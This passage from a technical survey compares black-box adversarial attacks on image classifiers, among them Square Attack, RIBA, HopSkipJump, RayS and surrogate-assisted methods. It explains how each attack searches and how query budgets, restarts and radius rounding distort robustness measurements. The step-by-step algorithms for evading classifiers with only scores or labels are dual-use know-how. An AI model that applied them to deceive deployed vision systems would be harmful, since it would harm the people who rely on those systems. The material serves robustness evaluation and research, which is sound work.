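| Up to 10 | 0.05 | 7.16 | 7 | 676 |
| 11 to 50 | 0.025 | 5.06 | 5 | 784 |
| 51 to 200 | 0.0125 | 3.58 | 4 | 841 |
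| 201 to 1,000 | 0.00625 | 2.53 | 3 | 900 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.003125 | 1.79 | 2 | 961 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 0.0016 or less | 1.26 or less | 1 | 1,024 |

The attack would therefore spend 80% of its iterations on single pixels. It draws at random from 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 combinations of pixel and colour, so 8,000 draws would miss about 38% of them.

The value 0.05 comes from the ImageNet experiments, where images are much larger. For CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues used p = 0.3, so the first square is 18 pixels wide and the squares shrink to single pixels only after iteration 8,000. They rescale the schedule when the number of iterations changes, so a run planned for 1,000 iterations shrinks its squares ten times sooner than one planned for 10,000. The shorter run's result can therefore differ from that of the longer run stopped after 1,000 iterations.

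Published code can also differ from the paper. Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, adds an extra halving of p after iteration 500, so with p = 0.05 the squares would be 2 pixels wide after that iteration and 1 pixel wide after iteration 1,000. By default it uses p = 0.8 and 5,000 queries, so its first squares are 29 pixels wide. Its rounding of random positions also keeps every square off the image's last row and column, so those 63 pixels never change after the initial stripes. A report that names only "Square Attack" therefore leaves out details that could affect the result.

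### Why squares?

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the shape of the changed region by how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values it covers by its weights and adds up the products. If every value under the filter changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It can change by the full amount only if the changed region covers the whole filter.

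A good shape for a given number of pixels is therefore one that holds the filter in as many positions as possible. An s by s filter fits into an a by b rectangle in

(a − s + 1) × (b − s + 1)

positions, provided neither side is shorter than s. With 36 pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 6 by 6 square gives 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle gives 14 and a 3 by 12 rectangle gives 10. A strip of 2 by 18 gives none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, is always best by this count.

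This argument concerns the largest possible change in a filter's output. To reach it, the signs of the pixel changes must match the signs of the filter's weights, and a square with one sign per colour often won't match them. If an edge-detecting filter's weights add up to zero, its output doesn't change inside such a square, except where clipping makes the pixel changes uneven. We also can't tell from the count whether a large change in the first layer leads to a wrong label.

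The attack uses one sign per colour within a square because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, which Bandits also exploits. Suppose that all 49 gradient values for one colour in a 7 by 7 square are equal. Moving all 49 pixel values in the same direction then has 49 times the effect of moving one. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 5.6 times the effect of moving one. Half of the one-sign squares move the values in the wrong direction, but the attack rejects those.

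### Which parts of the design save queries?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices by changing parts of the attack and counting the queries. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a radius of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Every version fooled the network on every image it had initially classified correctly.

| Changed pixels | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
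|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random pixels | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Random pixels | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all colours | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
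| Square | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing neighbouring pixels together makes the largest difference. With one sign per colour, it cuts the mean number of queries from 339 to 73. The exact shape matters less, since rectangles with random proportions bring the mean to 93. The filter argument may therefore account for the last 20 queries. Repeating the final version with ten random seeds gave a mean of 72 with a standard deviation of 2, so even the smaller gaps are unlikely to be due to luck.

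The stripes mostly help with easy images, so they affect the median more than the mean. On another undefended ImageNet network, VGG-16-BN, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the successfully attacked images. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to this pattern, but did not derive this sensitivity from theory.

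These results may not hold to the same degree on CIFAR-10. Its images have about a fiftieth as many pixels, so grouping pixels helps less, and a defended network may be less sensitive to stripes.

### What the convergence result covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that one form of random search makes progress in the long run. They assume a smooth loss whose gradient changes at a limited rate, and random steps that average to zero. The steps must also have a limited average size and, on average, a large enough component along any given direction. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations, then

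the smallest expected gradient length over the run ≤ a constant/√T

Given enough iterations, the search reaches points where the loss is nearly flat. The margin at such a point may still be well above zero, and an adversarial image may exist elsewhere.

The theorem applies to a variant that draws a separate sign for every value in the square. This variant needed 153 queries in the ablation. It also leaves out the projection, so the image may move any distance from the original. The final attack, which uses one sign per colour channel, fails the condition on directions. If the slopes alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard, a 2 by 2 square covers as many rising slopes as falling ones, so their effects cancel and the square has no component along the gradient. The final attack also can't shrink its steps indefinitely, since even a one-pixel proposal adds or subtracts 2ε.

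The proof makes random search a reasonable general method, but gives no guarantee for Square Attack at a fixed radius and budget.

### Learning where to search

Square Attack draws the position and colour of each square in the same way throughout a run, regardless of earlier query results. Newer attacks try to use those results to improve their proposals.

Roith and colleagues use a group of candidate images. In each round, the candidates move towards an average weighted in favour of the more successful ones, and the attack adds random noise so that the search keeps trying new images. When the noise consisted of random squares, this method needed an average of 96 queries against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, more than the 73 reported for Square Attack, which improves a single image.

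An attack can also learn the distribution from which it draws changes. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, mention two earlier attacks, RLAB and QTRL, that train a search program in advance and apply it to new images. Their own attack, RIBA, learns from scratch on each image.

RIBA stores the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each of the 3,072 colour values and draws one number from each distribution. It passes each number through tanh, a smooth function with outputs between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by ε, which keeps the perturbation within the radius. It then queries the classifier with the perturbed image and records the log-probability of the most probable wrong class minus that of the true class. RIBA searches for perturbations that raise this difference, which is the margin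 with its sign reversed.

After each query, RIBA trains a small network, the critic, to predict this score from the perturbation. The critic has one hidden layer of six units and is in effect a surrogate model for a single image. Because the attacker has the critic's weights, RIBA can compute the critic's gradient and use it to adjust the means and spreads. Another term in the training objective keeps the spreads from collapsing too early. Each query leads to 40 updates of the critic and 120 updates of the distribution, so RIBA uses fewer queries but more computation on the attacker's side.

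Krone and colleagues compared three attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 94.98% ordinary accuracy. They used all 9,498 correctly classified test images, a radius of 8/255 and a budget of 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

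RIBA needed 27% fewer queries than Square Attack on average. Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 but used the suggested settings for the other attacks, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

The advantage was less consistent on ImageNet. Against Inception-v3, a convolutional network, Square Attack needed fewer queries than RIBA by both mean (221 against 239) and median (31 against 66), but on the hardest 5% of images it averaged 2,779 queries to RIBA's 2,069. Against a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, RIBA had the lower median (79 against 102) but the higher mean (311 against 204). Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes work less well on transformers. Square Attack still succeeded on 99.9% of images against the transformer, so it doesn't depend on a convolutional target.

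### Do the savings carry over to defended networks?

The ResNet-18 comparison doesn't show whether RIBA would also beat Square Attack on an adversarially trained network. Both attacks fooled the undefended network on every image, so they could differ only in speed. A defended network still classifies many images correctly when the query budget runs out, so a tester mainly wants to know which attack fools it on more images.

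Krone and colleagues ran RIBA on one strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, again at 8/255. It succeeded on 18% of 100 images that the network had initially classified correctly, the same share as a gradient-based attack with 10,000 steps. They didn't run Square Attack on this network, so the result can't be used to compare the two black-box attacks. With only 100 images, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

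Faster successes would save little on such a network. RIBA's successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average, while each failure used the full 10,000. The average over all 100 images is therefore

0.18 × 1,117 + 0.82 × 10,000 ≈ 8,400 queries

of which the successes account for only about 200. Cutting the cost of each success by 27% would reduce the total by less than 1%.

A better search method can still matter on defended networks if it finds adversarial images that other methods miss. Parsimonious did so on Moon and colleagues' adversarially trained network, where it succeeded 18.5 percentage points more often than NES. RIBA's lead on the hardest Inception-v3 images gives some reason to hope for a similar gain, but that network was undefended. A direct test would run RIBA and Square Attack on the same defended networks and the same few thousand images, with equal budgets and equal tuning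 effort.

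## What changes when the attacker sees only labels or has a model of their own?

The attacks described so far use the classifier's scores to judge whether a change helped. Many services return only a label, so the attacker cannot tell from most queries whether it is making progress. But an attacker may have a surrogate model, and using its gradients can save many queries to the target.

### Why a label-only search starts from a wrong answer

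When the classifier returns only the label "cat", NES measures a slope of zero in every direction around the blurry cat, and Square Attack cannot determine which squares help. Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. There, the direction of a tiny change determines whether the label is "cat" or "dog".

Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, usually far outside the permitted radius. They then move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong:

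minimise the largest |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, subject to f(x′) ≠ y

A starting image is easy to find. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) blends the original with random noise, increasing the share of noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, it starts from a real image of the target class.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind, in 2017. It tries random steps that bring the image closer to the original and keeps a step if the label stays wrong. It discards all other steps, although they also carry information about where the boundary lies.

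Two later attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT, search for the direction from the original image in which the boundary is closest. They measure the distance in one direction by binary search, repeatedly querying the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half in which the label switches. OPT estimates how this distance changes with the direction, which takes several binary searches per step. Sign-OPT only checks whether the boundary is closer in a slightly different direction. Each check takes one query at the current distance, because a wrong label there means the boundary is closer.

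### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump estimates which way the boundary faces. Its l-infinity version repeats four steps:

1. Find the boundary by binary search between the misclassified image and the original. Each midpoint is a clipped copy of the misclassified image, with every colour value limited to a smaller distance from its original.
2. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B of length 1, and query the boundary image shifted by a small distance δ along each. Record φ = +1 if the label is wrong and φ = −1 if it is correct.
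3. Subtract the average φ from each φ, multiply each direction by the result and add them up. The sum approximates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the region of wrong labels.
4. Move every colour value by the same amount in the direction of the normal's sign. If the label becomes correct again, halve the step until it stays wrong.

The fourth step moves the image deeper into the region of wrong labels, so that the next binary search can bring it closer to the original. Subtracting the average matters because binary search stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so most of the φ values may be +1. Without the subtraction, this imbalance would add a random sum of directions to the estimate.

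Labels alone give a surprisingly accurate estimate of the normal to the decision boundary. Suppose that the boundary is flat and the image lies exactly on it. With 100 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the estimate's cosine with the true normal is about 0.14, compared with about 0.18 if the attacker saw the score for each query. The label-based estimate is thus about 80% as accurate, and 57% more queries would make up the difference. A label-only attacker needs even more extra queries to reach the boundary and return to it after each step.

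With the settings that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright recommend, each binary search on a CIFAR-10 image takes 24 queries. B, the number of queries used to estimate the gradient direction in each round, starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds. Their convergence proof covers an idealised version that minimises Euclidean distance and knows the exact gradient. The l-infinity version uses the sign of the gradient estimate because this was faster in practice.

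On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the earlier attacks. These are the median l-infinity distances between the original and the closest misclassified image found, where a radius of 8/255 is 0.031:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| OPT | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
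| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |

Boundary Attack was at a disadvantage here, since its inventors designed it for Euclidean distance.

HopSkipJump's test changes are too small for ordinary image files to store. The recommended δ is the current distance divided by 3,072, so at a distance of 0.031 a typical colour value changes by about one twenty-thousandth of a colour level. Rounding to whole levels would turn all 100 test images into the same file. A larger δ would avoid this but would carry the same risk from curvature as a larger σ in NES.

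### How to score a distance at a fixed radius

A minimum-distance attack returns a distance rᵢ for each image, which is the l-infinity distance of the closest misclassified version it found. To get a robust accuracy at radius ε, the tester counts the attack as successful if rᵢ ≤ ε:

measured robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and rᵢ > ε

Suppose an attack finds distances of 3, 6 and 11 colour levels for three images. It succeeds on two at a radius of 8/255 and on one at 4/255. A single run can therefore give the measured accuracy at every radius, whereas Square Attack needs a separate run for each. These accuracies are still only upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

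HopSkipJump brought about 70% of the images within 8/255 after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to do the same.

This way of scoring is fair only if the attack minimises l-infinity distance. An attack that minimises Euclidean distance may change one colour value by 20 levels and hardly change the rest, which would count as a failure at 8/255 although the total change is small. The query count also depends on when the attack stops. A tester interested in one radius should stop as soon as rᵢ falls to ε, because further queries only shrink a perturbation that is already small enough.

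### RayS: searching over signs

RayS makes no gradient estimates at all. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, restrict the search to directions in which every colour value moves by the same amount, up or down. A direction s is thus a list of 3,072 signs, and the attack looks for the one with the smallest distance to the boundary:

r(s) = the smallest r for which f(x + r s) ≠ y

Clipping keeps each colour value between 0 and 1. The attack starts with the same sign everywhere and an infinite best distance, so its first test image is plain black or white. It then proceeds as follows:

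1. Flip the signs in one block of the list.
2. Query the image at the current best distance in the new direction. If the label is correct, undo the flip and go to the next block.
3. If the label is wrong, use binary search to find the shorter distance at which it switches, and keep the flip.
4. After trying every block, cut the blocks in half and start again.

The second step, which Chen and Gu call a fast check, saves most of the queries. Suppose the best distance so far is 20 colour levels. RayS tests each flip with one query at 20 levels, and only a flip that helps needs a binary search, which takes about seven more queries for a precision of a quarter of a level. The check can discard a better direction if the classifier is wrong at 12 levels but right again at 20.

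RayS suits the l-infinity constraint because, like Parsimonious and Square Attack, it searches the corners of the permitted box. Each RayS direction passes through one corner of the box at every radius, and the distance along that direction is the l-infinity distance, so the attack minimises the distance the tester scores. OPT and Sign-OPT instead measure Euclidean distance, along directions that may concentrate the change in a few values.

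Chen and Gu compared the label-only attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images, using an undefended seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, a radius of 0.031 and at most 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT | 31.0% | 2,253 | 1,531 |
| Sign-OPT | 60.1% | 2,601 | 1,649 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 1,022 | 714 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 793 | 344 |

The query figures cover only successful attacks, so OPT's lower mean partly reflects the fact that it succeeded only on easier images.

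HopSkipJump and RayS are almost tied on success rate here, but not on defended networks. Chen and Gu also attacked two well-known defended networks with up to 40,000 queries per image. One used standard adversarial training. The other used TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. This is the accuracy that remained on 1,000 test images:

| Attack | Output used | Adversarial training | TRADES |
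|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Sign-OPT | Label | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 76.8% | 71.6% |
| RayS | Label | 54.0% | 57.3% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 52.7% | 56.1% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 50.9% | 56.1% |

On these networks, RayS, which uses only labels, brings accuracy within about three points of what the best score-based attack leaves. HopSkipJump also uses only labels but leaves accuracy 14 to 23 points higher than RayS does. The choice of search method therefore matters much more than access to scores, at least with a budget this large.

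An attack that uses scores can even do worse than one that sees only labels. On three other defended networks, RayS, which sees only labels, lowered accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points more than Square Attack, which uses scores. Chen and Gu suggest that a loss may be a poor guide to how close an image is to becoming adversarial. RayS instead compares distances to the decision boundary, and a smaller distance always means a better adversarial image.

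### Sending ready-made images

The simplest way to use a surrogate is to make adversarial images on it and send them to the target. A single query shows whether an image works. But many gradient steps can fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Attackers try to prevent this by randomly transforming the image before each step or by attacking several surrogates at once.

Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of such techniques on ImageNet at a radius of 0.03. The best pair, random local transformations with an ensemble of five surrogates, fooled the 17 targets 78.5% of the time on average. Those targets included the five surrogates, so the average overstates how well the images transfer to unfamiliar models.

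Defended targets are harder to fool this way. Zheng and colleagues found very little transfer between normally trained and adversarially trained ImageNet networks. They suggest that the two kinds of network rely on visual patterns of different fineness, or frequency, so a perturbation that disrupts one has little effect on the other.

### Using the surrogate's gradient as a hint

If adversarial images made on the surrogate fail against the target, the surrogate's gradient may still help estimate the target's gradient. Cheng and colleagues' prior-guided random gradient-free attack (P-RGF) uses random directions, as NES does, but biases them towards the surrogate's gradient, which serves as a transfer-based prior. It then measures the target's response to correct the estimate.

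A simplified version shows how much the hint is worth. Let a be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. The attacker spends one pair of queries on the surrogate's direction and n − 1 pairs on random directions perpendicular to it and to each other. If the loss is linear, the best estimate from these n slopes satisfies

average cosine² = a² + (1 − a²)(n − 1)/(d − 1)

where d is again 3,072. With a = 0.3 and 50 pairs, the cosine is about 0.32. An attacker without a surrogate would need about 320 pairs to match this. With a = 0.05, the cosine is only 0.136, little better than the 0.128 that 50 random pairs give without a surrogate.

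By the same formula, the extra queries add little when the surrogate is good. At a = 0.3, the surrogate's direction alone has a cosine of 0.30, and the other 49 pairs raise it only to 0.32. The extra queries help more when the surrogate is poor, because they then supply most of what the attacker knows.

Subspace Attack searches only along surrogate gradients and their combinations. Suppose three surrogates' gradients are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's gradient. Measuring the slope along all three takes six queries, and the best combination has a cosine of 0.52 with the target's gradient. If the three gradients were identical, the cosine would stay at 0.3. Surrogates that make different errors are therefore more useful together than near-copies. But a search within three fixed directions cannot find the rest of the target's gradient, however many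 queries it uses.

Meta Conditional Generator (MCG), described by Zheng and colleagues, also learns from the target during the attack. It starts with a generator, a network trained in advance to produce perturbations. MCG first adapts the generator to the current image, then adjusts the surrogate to imitate the target's earlier answers. Finally, it combines the generator with an existing query attack and uses the resulting images to refine the surrogate further. Queries for one image can therefore help with the next, so the average number of queries per image depends on how many images the attacker has already tried.

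A surrogate model can help even when the target returns only labels. CISA, the strongest label-only attack in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, first uses a surrogate to make a misclassified image, then uses further queries to shrink the perturbation.

### What the query count leaves out

A query count covers only the queries sent to the target model, so it leaves out any preparation. An attack that needs three queries may depend on weeks of preparation, while Square Attack needs about a hundred queries but no preparation.

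Chen, Jordan and Wainwright point out that transfer attacks often need a carefully designed surrogate or access to some of the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, researchers can train surrogates on the same 50,000 public images as the target, but an attacker may need fewer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) reports an average success rate of 98.4% with surrogates trained on only 5,000 of those images. The method saves copies of one network at different points in its training and uses them as an ensemble.

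The attacker also needs computation to train and use surrogates. Gubri, in a doctoral thesis on transfer attacks, proposes a way to produce varied surrogates with less computation, and reports a reduction in training computation from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops, where one exaflop is a billion billion arithmetic operations. Using 20 surrogates with ten gradient steps then requires 200 gradients per image before the attacker sends any queries.

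The surrogate's similarity to the target is harder to express as a number of queries. If the surrogate has the same design, training data and training method as the target, its gradient already contains much of what a score-based attacker would need queries to learn. A tester who chooses such a surrogate gives the attack this information without adding to the query count. A result from a surrogate-assisted attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports which surrogates the attack used and how they were trained.

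### Do queries help once the attacker has a surrogate?

Results from two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether combining surrogates with queries helps. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues rank surrogate-assisted attacks first among score-based attacks, with MCG at the top and P-RGF close behind. In TransferBench, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that build images on an ensemble of surrogates and refine them with queries. They found that this refinement brought little or no benefit across 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

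*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes BASES, an example of what Brau and colleagues tested. BASES gives each surrogate a weight and computes the perturbation that best fools the weighted ensemble. It queries the target with the perturbed image, adjusts the weights according to the score and tries again. Because it searches over only one number per surrogate, it can succeed within a few queries if some mixture of surrogates resembles the target.

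Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Zheng and colleagues compare surrogate-assisted attacks with attacks that have no surrogate, such as Square Attack and NES. Brau and colleagues compare them with other surrogate-assisted attacks, including transfer attacks that make no queries and a "naive average" that weights all surrogates equally and queries the target only to check for success. In this comparison, they found that refining the weights never improved on the naive average. Both results can hold if the surrogates provide most of the advantage and refining the weights adds little, as in the calculation with a = 0.3.

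An attack's success also depends on the choice of surrogates. When Brau and colleagues used surrogates from different network families than the target, success rates fell sharply. They conclude that similarity between surrogates and target explains most of the gains that earlier papers credited to better algorithms. This explanation cannot be ruled out for BlackboxBench's ranking, because its published list of settings leaves MCG's surrogate blank and has no entries for P-RGF, Subspace Attack or BASES.

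Differences between the targets explain less of the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues base their overall ranking on a single undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, whereas Brau and colleagues also attack defended networks. But Brau and colleagues found the refined attacks worse than the baselines in every scenario, including those with undefended targets, so defences alone cannot explain the disagreement. MCG also kept its lead when Zheng and colleagues attacked defended ImageNet networks, with a success rate only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50. That test was not very demanding, though, because attacks had up to 100,000 queries and one of the two adversarially trained networks was trained to resist changes of only 1/255, about an eighth of the largest change the attacks could make.

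The two benchmarks also tested different attacks. The eight refinement attacks that Brau and colleagues list include Subspace Attack and BASES, but not MCG or P-RGF. BASES can only mix the surrogates it has, while P-RGF also explores random directions and MCG changes its surrogate in response to the target. With a poor surrogate and thousands of queries, P-RGF and MCG could still learn a good deal that no fixed ensemble contains. TransferBench is therefore strong evidence against reweighting a fixed ensemble, but it doesn't show whether P-RGF and MCG make good use of their queries. Its 17 settings also provide limited evidence about CIFAR-10, since eight of the 11 targets are ImageNet classifiers.

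Both benchmarks suggest that well-defended classifiers are hard to attack efficiently. Brau and colleagues describe reliable, query-efficient transfer attacks as an open challenge. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that even advanced black-box attacks struggled against adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and that transfer worked better when the surrogate and the target were similarly robust. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can easily get a robust surrogate by downloading the weights of a defended network from RobustBench, which offers many. A fair test of surrogate-assisted attacks on a defended network should therefore use defended surrogates, excluding any that share the target's weights.

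## How do the query budget and the radius change the measured robustness?

A fair comparison between attacks also requires the same query budget and radius. Extra queries can only bring the measured robust accuracy closer to the true value, which does not depend on the query budget. A larger radius can lower the true value itself because it permits more altered images.

### Accuracy against queries

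Write qᵢ for the number of the query at which an attack first gets a wrong label for image i. Set qᵢ to 0 if the classifier already gets the unaltered image wrong, and to infinity if the attack never succeeds. Then, for a budget of Q queries,

measured robust accuracy at Q = (1/N) × the number of images i for which qᵢ > Q

A single run at the largest query budget gives the measured robustness at every smaller budget. The curve of robustness against budget starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and never rises, because the attacker can keep an image that fools the classifier once the search has found it.

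Dong and colleagues advise researchers to publish this curve instead of one point on it. They give the example of two defences that both end at zero accuracy, one after 10 attack steps and the other after 100. The final accuracy alone would not show that the second is harder to attack, though neither has any true robustness. The speed of the fall measures how much effort the attack takes, and only the lowest point on the curve matters for bounding the true robust accuracy.

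Budgets of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 queries are common. Torchattacks uses 5,000 by default for Square Attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 as standard, and Dong and colleagues allowed 20,000. The effect of this choice depends on the attack and the target.

The query budget hardly changes the measured robustness of an undefended network when the attack is fast. In the ResNet-18 test by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack and RIBA both broke every initially correct image within 10,000 queries, so measured robustness would still have been zero with a budget of 20,000. The two attacks differed only at smaller query limits, where RIBA had the higher success rate at every limit plotted.

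When an attack is slow, the query budget can determine whether a classifier appears robust. In a test by Chen and colleagues, Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to succeed on about 70% of the images at 8/255. After 5,000 queries, its median distance was still more than three times that radius, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a fairly robust classifier.

On defended networks, a fast attack's successes also tend to come early. When RIBA broke 18 of 100 images on an adversarially trained network, the successes took about 20,100 queries in total, so at most four of them can have needed more than 5,000 each. Halving the 10,000-query budget would therefore have left a success rate of at least 14%. These figures do not show how many more images RIBA would have broken with 20,000 queries.

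### Runs planned for different lengths

Using one run to measure robustness at several query budgets assumes that the attack's behavior doesn't depend on its planned length. HopSkipJump satisfies this assumption because the number of queries in each round depends only on how many rounds have passed. Given the same random numbers, the first 1,000 queries of a 20,000-query run are identical to those of a 1,000-query run.

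Square Attack's schedule of square sizes depends on the planned number of iterations, so the start of a long run differs from a run planned to be short. At iteration 900 on CIFAR-10, a run planned for 1,000 iterations is changing single pixels, while one planned for 10,000 is still trying squares 6 pixels wide. The long run's curve may therefore overstate the classifier's accuracy against an attacker with only 1,000 queries. Any attack that shrinks its steps over a planned number of rounds has the same problem.

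When the runs for different query budgets are planned separately, measured robustness can rise with the budget, because a 1,000-query run may happen to break an image that a 5,000-query run misses. A tester who wants a valid upper bound can count the image as broken if either run succeeds, but the two runs together use up to 6,000 queries. Testers should therefore report whether their points come from one run or several, and how long each run was meant to last.

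### Restarts

A search can get stuck, so testers often run an attack several times from different random starts and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. If each run has an independent chance s of breaking the image, the chance that at least one of R runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ᴿ

An image with a 5% chance per run would fall within 50 runs with a probability of 92%.

When an attack is run several times on each image, the total number of queries can be much larger than the stated budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack 50 runs of 20,000 queries each on defended classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Roith and colleagues count this as 1,000,000 queries per image. They gave their own attack the same total, divided into five runs with budgets from 10,000 to 400,000. A table that listed only "20,000 queries" for Square Attack would understate its maximum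 number of queries per image by a factor of 50.

Restarts greatly lowered the measured accuracy of one CIFAR-10 classifier that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested at a radius of 16/255. Its developers had trained it with logit squeezing, which discourages large scores. A gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to 27.0% after one run and 1.7% after 100. If every run had the same chance of breaking every image, five runs would have brought the accuracy below 1%. Some images are evidently much harder to break than others, so later restarts break fewer additional images.

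Measured accuracy can rise with more runs if the test images also change. On one of the MNIST classifiers, single runs of Square Attack left 87.0% of 1,000 images correctly classified, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over ten random seeds. The 50-run test of the same classifier left 88.25% of 10,000 images correctly classified. Extra runs can't raise the accuracy on the same images, so the change of images must have raised it by more than the extra runs lowered it.

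### Why an average number of queries can mislead

Papers often summarise an attack's speed by the average number of queries over its successes. This favours attacks that give up on hard images. Suppose that two attacks each try 100 images with a budget of 10,000 queries:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images broken | 90 | 30 |
| Mean queries over successes | 900 | 300 |
| Mean queries with failures counted as 10,000 | 1,810 | 7,090 |

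A may be faster than B on the 30 images that B breaks, even though B looks three times as fast when the average covers only successes. If A needed an average of 200 queries for those 30 images and 1,250 for the other 60, its overall average would still be 900.

The last row includes the failures. For A, the total is 90 × 900 + 10 × 10,000 = 181,000 queries, or 1,810 per image. For B, it is 30 × 300 + 70 × 10,000 = 709,000, or 7,090 per image. In general, for M initially correct images,

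mean queries including failures = (1/M) × the sum over i of min(qᵢ, Q)

This average equals the area under the curve of surviving images from 0 to Q queries, because each image adds one unit for every query it survives. It therefore reflects both how many images the attack breaks and how quickly it breaks them.

The average depends on the budget. If the tester doubled the budget to 20,000 and neither attack broke any more images, A's average would rise to 2,810 and B's to 14,090, although neither attack had become any worse. A median over all images is less sensitive to the budget. A's median would stay the same, since A breaks more than half of the images within the original budget. B's median is unknown but above the budget, because B breaks fewer than half of the images within it.

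Andriushchenko and colleagues encountered this bias on ImageNet, in a test that limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation. Against Inception-v3, SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When each attack's queries were averaged over only the images it broke, SimBA used 651 and Square Attack 1,100. On the images that SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all broke, the order reversed, with averages of 647 for SimBA and 352 for Square Attack. This comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the hard images, where Square Attack also had an advantage because it failed less often. Counting every failure as 10,000 queries gives averages of about 3,970 for SimBA and 1,730 for Square Attack.

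### When two radii are almost the same

Papers on CIFAR-10 variously give the usual radius as 0.03, 0.031 or 8/255. The three numbers look interchangeable, but an ordinary image file stores only whole colour levels. The largest whole-level change within a radius ε is 255ε, rounded down:

| Radius | 255 × radius | Whole levels allowed | Settings per colour value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 7 | 15 |
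| 0.031 | 7.905 | 7 | 15 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 12 | 25 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 16 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 25 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 51 | 103 |

The number of settings assumes that the original value is far enough from 0 and 255.

Most experiments pass decimal values straight to the network without saving an image file, so a radius of 0.031 falls short of 8/255 by only about a tenth of a colour level. The gap grows to a full level when the tester saves the result, because image files store whole levels. For example, raising a red value of 120 by 0.031, or 7.905 levels, gives 127.905. Rounding to the nearest level gives 128, which is outside the radius. Rounding towards the original gives 127, which is within the radius, but the smaller change may no longer fool the classifier. The tester should therefore round the image before querying the classifier.

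Recent papers also use radii that differ by much more than rounding. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, uses the common budget of 10,000 queries but a radius of 0.05 for its main CIFAR-10 tests and 0.1 for some others. At 0.05, an attacker can change each value by up to 12 levels, compared with 8 at a radius of 8/255.

### GRAPE and a radius of 0.2

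*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) tested an optimisation method on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.2, or 51 colour levels. At this radius, a red value of 120 can become anything from 69 to 171. The attacker can turn any picture whose values all lie between 0.3 and 0.7 into a plain grey square, so the assumption that a permitted change preserves the true class fails for these low-contrast pictures.

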